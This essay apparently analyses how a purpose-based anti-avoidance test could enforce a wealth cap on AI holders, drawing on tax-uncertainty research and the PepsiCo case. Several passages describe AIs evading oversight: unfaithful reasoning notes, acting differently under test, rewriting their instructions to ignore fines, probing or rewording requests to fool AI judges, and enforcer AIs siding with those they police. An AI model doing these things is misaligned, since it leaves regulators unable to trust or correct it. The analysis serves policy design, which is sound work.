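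Honest holders might even accept a lower cap if it were clearer. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, use similar reasoning to explain why large, well-advised companies lobby for clear rules, even less favourable ones. When a standard becomes vaguer, a company gains very little from the small adjustments it can make to its conduct, while the greater risk of trouble with the regulator hurts it directly.

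### What uncertainty has cost investors

Businesses say that legal doubt matters to them. The OECD surveyed more than 700 companies for *Tax Certainty* (2017), its report with the IMF, and over 60 per cent said that uncertainty about corporate income tax and VAT was very or extremely important in deciding whether and where to invest.

Companies have a reason to exaggerate in surveys like this, because they would like governments to be more accommodating. Economic theory doesn't settle whether uncertainty is harmful either. A company that can wait until a tax rate is known may gain from uncertainty, since it can invest more if the rate turns out low and less if it turns out high. The few empirical studies mostly find harm. In one that the report cites, a doubling of policy uncertainty was associated with a fall of about 8.7 per cent in the investment rate of American public companies. Tax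 provisions that were about to expire accounted for an important part of the effect, and investment took two or three years to recover.

*What creates tax uncertainty?* (Devereux, 2022) reports surveys of senior tax staff and advisers in 2016, 2018 and 2020. Respondents rated tax uncertainty as a bigger influence on investment than the level of tax. More than 96 per cent of those who answered for India called its taxes fairly or very uncertain, compared with fewer than 4 per cent for Japan.

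None of this isolates the effect of a purpose test. In rich countries, Devereux's respondents mainly blamed complicated tax codes and frequent changes, while those in poorer countries blamed inconsistent officials and courts. The Netherlands and Switzerland scored almost as well as Japan, although courts in both have long had doctrines against abuse of tax law. A standard seems to do much less harm where people trust the officials who apply it.

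India's experience fits this. In March 2012 its government proposed a GAAR that would have made taxpayers prove their innocence. Foreign investors objected, and the government postponed the rule three times, until April 2017. By then it had moved the burden of proof to the tax authority, narrowed the test from "one of the main purposes" to "the main purpose", exempted tax benefits of up to 30 million rupees and protected older investments. But investors had good reason to be nervous even without the GAAR, because the same 2012 bill also taxed some offshore share sales retroactively, after Vodafone had won a Supreme Court case about one such sale.

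Companies can protect themselves against uncertainty by saving. Devereux cites research showing that they hold more cash when their tax position is less certain. A capped AI can't do this so easily, because if it sets aside $2 million for a possible penalty, the money still counts towards its $10 million cap.

### Eleven judges on PepsiCo

Good officials and courts can't remove all the doubt, because good judges disagree. PepsiCo and a related American company let Schweppes Australia bottle and sell their drinks. Schweppes bought the flavour concentrate from a PepsiCo subsidiary in Australia and paid nothing separately to use the brands. The tax authority argued that part of the price was really a royalty for the brands, on which the American companies owed tax. Failing that, it argued that they owed the diverted profits tax, an anti-avoidance measure that applies when a principal purpose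 of a scheme is to get a tax benefit.

The trial judge sided with the authority, but an appeal court reversed the decision by two to one. The High Court of Australia then ruled for the companies in *Commissioner of Taxation v PepsiCo Inc* (2025). The split was four to three, according to Pasialis and Wang's *High Court confirms no royalty withholding tax and no diverted profits tax* (2025). Over the three stages, six judges thought the companies owed no diverted profits tax and five thought they did.

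According to Allens' *High Court clarifies tax treatment of IP embedded royalties in PepsiCo case* (2025), all three appeal court judges agreed that if the companies had received a tax benefit, getting it was a principal purpose. They disagreed about whether there was a benefit, which depended on what the companies might reasonably have done instead. The majority didn't think a contract in which Schweppes paid a royalty was a reasonable alternative.

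A regulator would face the same problem with the gift to the successor. To show that the gift got round the cap, the regulator might have to show what the AI would otherwise have done with the $4 million. If the AI would have spent the money on charity or research, the gift freed no room under the cap.

### Proving why an AI did something

Courts usually infer a company's purpose from the structure of a deal and from what its staff wrote down, such as the email asking how much Patel's businesses could pay into his captive insurer. An AI could leave far better evidence. Many current systems write out their reasoning before they act, and a regulator could require them to keep it, along with the logs that Salib and Goldstein suggest.

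But written reasoning can leave out what drove a decision. Anthropic researchers tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints about the answers to test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, the hint appeared in its reasoning only about a quarter of the time. Newer models may do better or worse.

An AI can also defeat a cap without noticing, as Liu and colleagues' experiment suggested. Training may have taught it to favour arrangements that preserve its wealth, even if it never thinks about the cap. Its notes would then show no bad purpose, and it would sincerely deny having one.

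Using the notes as evidence could also make them less informative. If an AI lost $4 million because of one sentence in its reasoning, developers would have a reason to train the next model to write blander notes. Safety researchers, who read the same notes for signs of dangerous plans, would then have less to go on.

A regulator with a copy of the AI could get evidence that is never available in human cases, by running the AI's decision again with the cap set at $100 million. If the AI made the gift in 90 of 100 runs under the real cap and in 88 under the higher one, the cap had little effect on the decision. If it made the gift in only five runs under the higher cap, the real cap was probably the reason for it. This would help with the question that divided the judges in PepsiCo, because the regulator could see what the AI does when the cap no longer matters.

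The experiment could easily go wrong, though. The regulator would need the AI's memory and a convincing copy of its business, and an AI that realised it was in a test might behave differently. A rerun also couldn't show whether a successor should count as a separate holder, which is a legal question.

Judges could infer purpose from outward facts alone, such as the timing of the gift and who controls the money now. Australian courts already judge purpose in roughly this way. An AI could then predict the outcome without guessing how a court will read its notes. But an innocent arrangement might fail because it looks suspicious, so a careful AI would also have to avoid arrangements that look improper.

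### When the planner can predict the judge

A vague standard deters people partly because they don't know where judges will draw the line. An AI that predicts judges well would lose much of that doubt. Suppose a planner has 100 possible arrangements and courts would cancel 80 of them. If it picks one at random, it has an 80 per cent chance of losing. If it can predict each result with 90 per cent accuracy, it will expect 26 arrangements to survive, and 18 of those will. Picking from those 26 cuts its chance of losing to about 31 per cent. At 99 per cent accuracy, the chance falls to about 4 per cent.

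In one sense this turns the standard back into a rule, since the planner knows the boundary beforehand and can stop just short of it. But the bare $10 million clause allows anything its words don't cover, while a standard that the AI can predict allows only what judges would accept after considering the purpose of the cap. If judges would cancel the five copies, the AI doesn't make them legal by predicting that.

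The planner gains from judges' mistakes because it can look for arrangements they wrongly approve. It would also gain from knowing which judges will hear a case. In a case as close as PepsiCo, that could matter more than knowing the law. Once judges see many similar arrangements, they can change their approach, which makes them harder to predict again.

Predicting how a court will rule helps an honest AI at least as much as one trying to evade the cap. In the board-seat example, an AI that knew where the court would draw the line could take five seats instead of three or none. Better prediction therefore probably makes a purpose test less burdensome for an honest AI, although the legislature can no longer rely on doubt to deter anyone.

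### Penalties and secure property

Penalties matter only to an AI that has something to lose and cares about losing it. In *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, Pearson considers whether the threat of losing money could restrain AI agents that no person or company answers for. For the threat to work, an agent would need a lasting identity, a use for money, and assets that courts can reach. Pearson thinks most agents would value money, since they need computing power to do anything.

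The identity condition is harder to meet. The legal entity that pays a fine may be different from the mixture of weights, code and context that made the decision. If the AI that made the gift has since been replaced, the fine falls on a system that had no part in the gift. An agent might also rewrite its own instructions so that fines no longer influence it, although it would then have less money for its goals.

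Pearson also warns that a fine can work like a price, so an agent stops thinking "this is wrong" and starts thinking "this costs $1 million". Pearson expects financial threats to work best on agents that already mostly want to comply. This is a problem for a purpose test, because uncertainty already makes those agents too cautious, and a determined planner may be hard to fine at all.

Salib and Goldstein accept that some penalties for AIs would have to look severe by human standards, because a breach may do no harm today but help an AI become uncontrollable later. They add that harsh penalties are less of a burden on very capable actors, who find compliance easy. That argument is reasonable for a clear duty, such as a ban on buying weapons, but under a purpose test a capable AI can still misjudge what a court will think of a gift it makes.

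The larger worry is that a power to cancel holdings afterwards makes property less secure, and their safety argument depends on secure property. How much this matters depends on what the AI stands to lose from a mistake.

In the model, attacking is worth 5,000 points to the AI and each trade is worth 3, so peace beats attacking after 1,667 trades. Suppose a regulator wrongly cancels the gain from one trade in ten. The AI then averages 2.7 points a trade and needs 1,852 trades, so peace is still clearly better. But if a mistake ends the AI's right to trade for good, and each trade carries a 1 in 1,000 risk of this, the AI can expect only about 1,000 trades, worth 3,000 points, and attacking looks better. Peace is then the better option only if the risk per trade is below 1 in 1,667.

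These schematic figures suggest that a purpose test is compatible with secure property if officials can take only the excess and leave the AI's other rights alone. The power to cancel should also expire after a few years. In *Deans Knight*, the Canadian tax case, the final ruling came 14 years after the deal, and an AI can hardly plan around a gift that officials may still undo that long afterward. But with a deadline, a clever arrangement becomes safe if officials don't notice it in time.

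### Ways to reduce the doubt

A safe harbour would be the cheapest way to help ordinary business. For instance, the law could treat a joint venture as passing the purpose test whenever an unrelated partner puts up at least half the money and holds at least half the votes. The translation AI could check this in seconds. But a safe harbour is a bright line, so planners can use it as the Benenson family used theirs. An AI might look for partners who meet the definition of "unrelated" but always vote as it wishes. If officials could ignore the safe harbour whenever they suspected this, holders that meant to comply could no longer rely on it.

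Advance rulings can deal with plans that fit no standard description. The IMF and OECD recommend timely rulings to make tax administration more predictable. An honest AI could describe its gift and wait for a binding answer, but a planner could use the same service to find the boundary. If the regulator allows an AI up to some unknown share of the votes in a venture, ten questions can locate the limit to within about a tenth of a percentage point, because each answer halves the range. Officials could discourage such probing by charging fees and ruling only on deals with a named partner.

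The number of requests is a bigger problem. If a million AI holders each asked for ten rulings a year, and each ruling took an official two hours, the regulator would need about 12,500 officials, and more to handle appeals. Pearson notes that AIs can act far more often than people and use any number of subagents, so courts that rely on human staff alone probably couldn't keep up.

A burden of proof that rises with size would save work on small cases. The regulator might have to prove a bad purpose for transfers under $1 million, while the AI would have to prove a good one above $5 million. In PepsiCo the companies had the burden of showing that the tax authority's alternative was unreasonable, and they won anyway, according to HWL Ebsworth's *PepsiCo fizzer High Court dismisses Commissioner's appeal*. A planner would respond by splitting a $6 million transfer into seven parts, each under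 $1 million, so the regulator would have to decide which transfers are related and add them together. Honest AIs with large holdings would have to keep evidence for every big decision in case someone questioned it years later.

Mandatory disclosure burdens even an honest holder. Devereux describes research by Jacob, Wentland and Wentland on an American rule that made companies tell the tax authority privately about their uncertain tax positions. Companies delayed and reduced large investments, especially if they were short of finance. Some of those investments may have depended on doubtful tax claims, in which case the rule was partly working as intended. An AI also can't report a problem it hasn't noticed, so the duty to report should depend on visible facts, such as a transfer to any system trained on the AI's own records. Somebody would have to read all the resulting reports, though most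 would involve no wrongdoing.

Getting permission before acting gives an AI holder the most certainty. Wells Fargo could exceed its asset cap only with prior written approval, and an AI might similarly need approval before it starts a copy or gives money to a successor. It could then rely on that approval, provided it had told the truth. But requiring permission causes delay and gives officials more power. A slow office can block any plan by doing nothing if silence counts as refusal, while a rule that treats 30 days of silence as approval lets a planner flood the office with requests and wait.

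AI could make rulings much faster. In *The Death of Rules and Standards* (2017), the law professors Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett predicted that lawmakers would set broad goals and machines would turn them into "microdirectives", exact instructions for each situation. A law might require people to drive safely, and a machine would give each driver the right speed for the road and weather. Under a wealth cap, a microdirective might allow the AI to give its successor $2.5 million this year. The AI would get the certainty of a bright-line rule without the legislature having to write millions of them.

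Current AI is probably not good enough to give such rulings. In *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025), the law professor Jonathan Choi found that language models' answers to questions of legal interpretation depended heavily on how the question was worded, how the answer was extracted and how the model had been trained. Later models may be more consistent, but a planner would exploit whatever inconsistency remained. If a bad plan had a 10 per cent chance of approval each time the planner reworded its request, it would have about an 88 per cent chance of being approved at least once in 20 independent attempts.

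The regulator could put every request into a fixed form, give it to several different models and send it to a person if their answers differed. If they differed on 1 per cent of ten million requests a year, people would still have to decide 100,000 cases. A planner with a copy of the system could also privately try different facts until some fooled every model. Keeping the system secret would make that harder, but would also stop honest AIs from checking their plans against it. Pearson adds that an AI capable enough to police other AIs may itself be hard to control, and might side with them.

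No single remedy suits all three of the translation AI's plans. A safe harbour would cover the joint venture, and the purpose test could deal with the chain of entities after it is set up. Advance permission makes most sense for gifts to successors and for new copies, which are rare, hard to reverse and hard to judge by purpose alone. If a million AIs each made one such request every five years, and each request took ten hours to review, the regulator would need about 1,250 officials, a tenth of the number needed to rule on everything.
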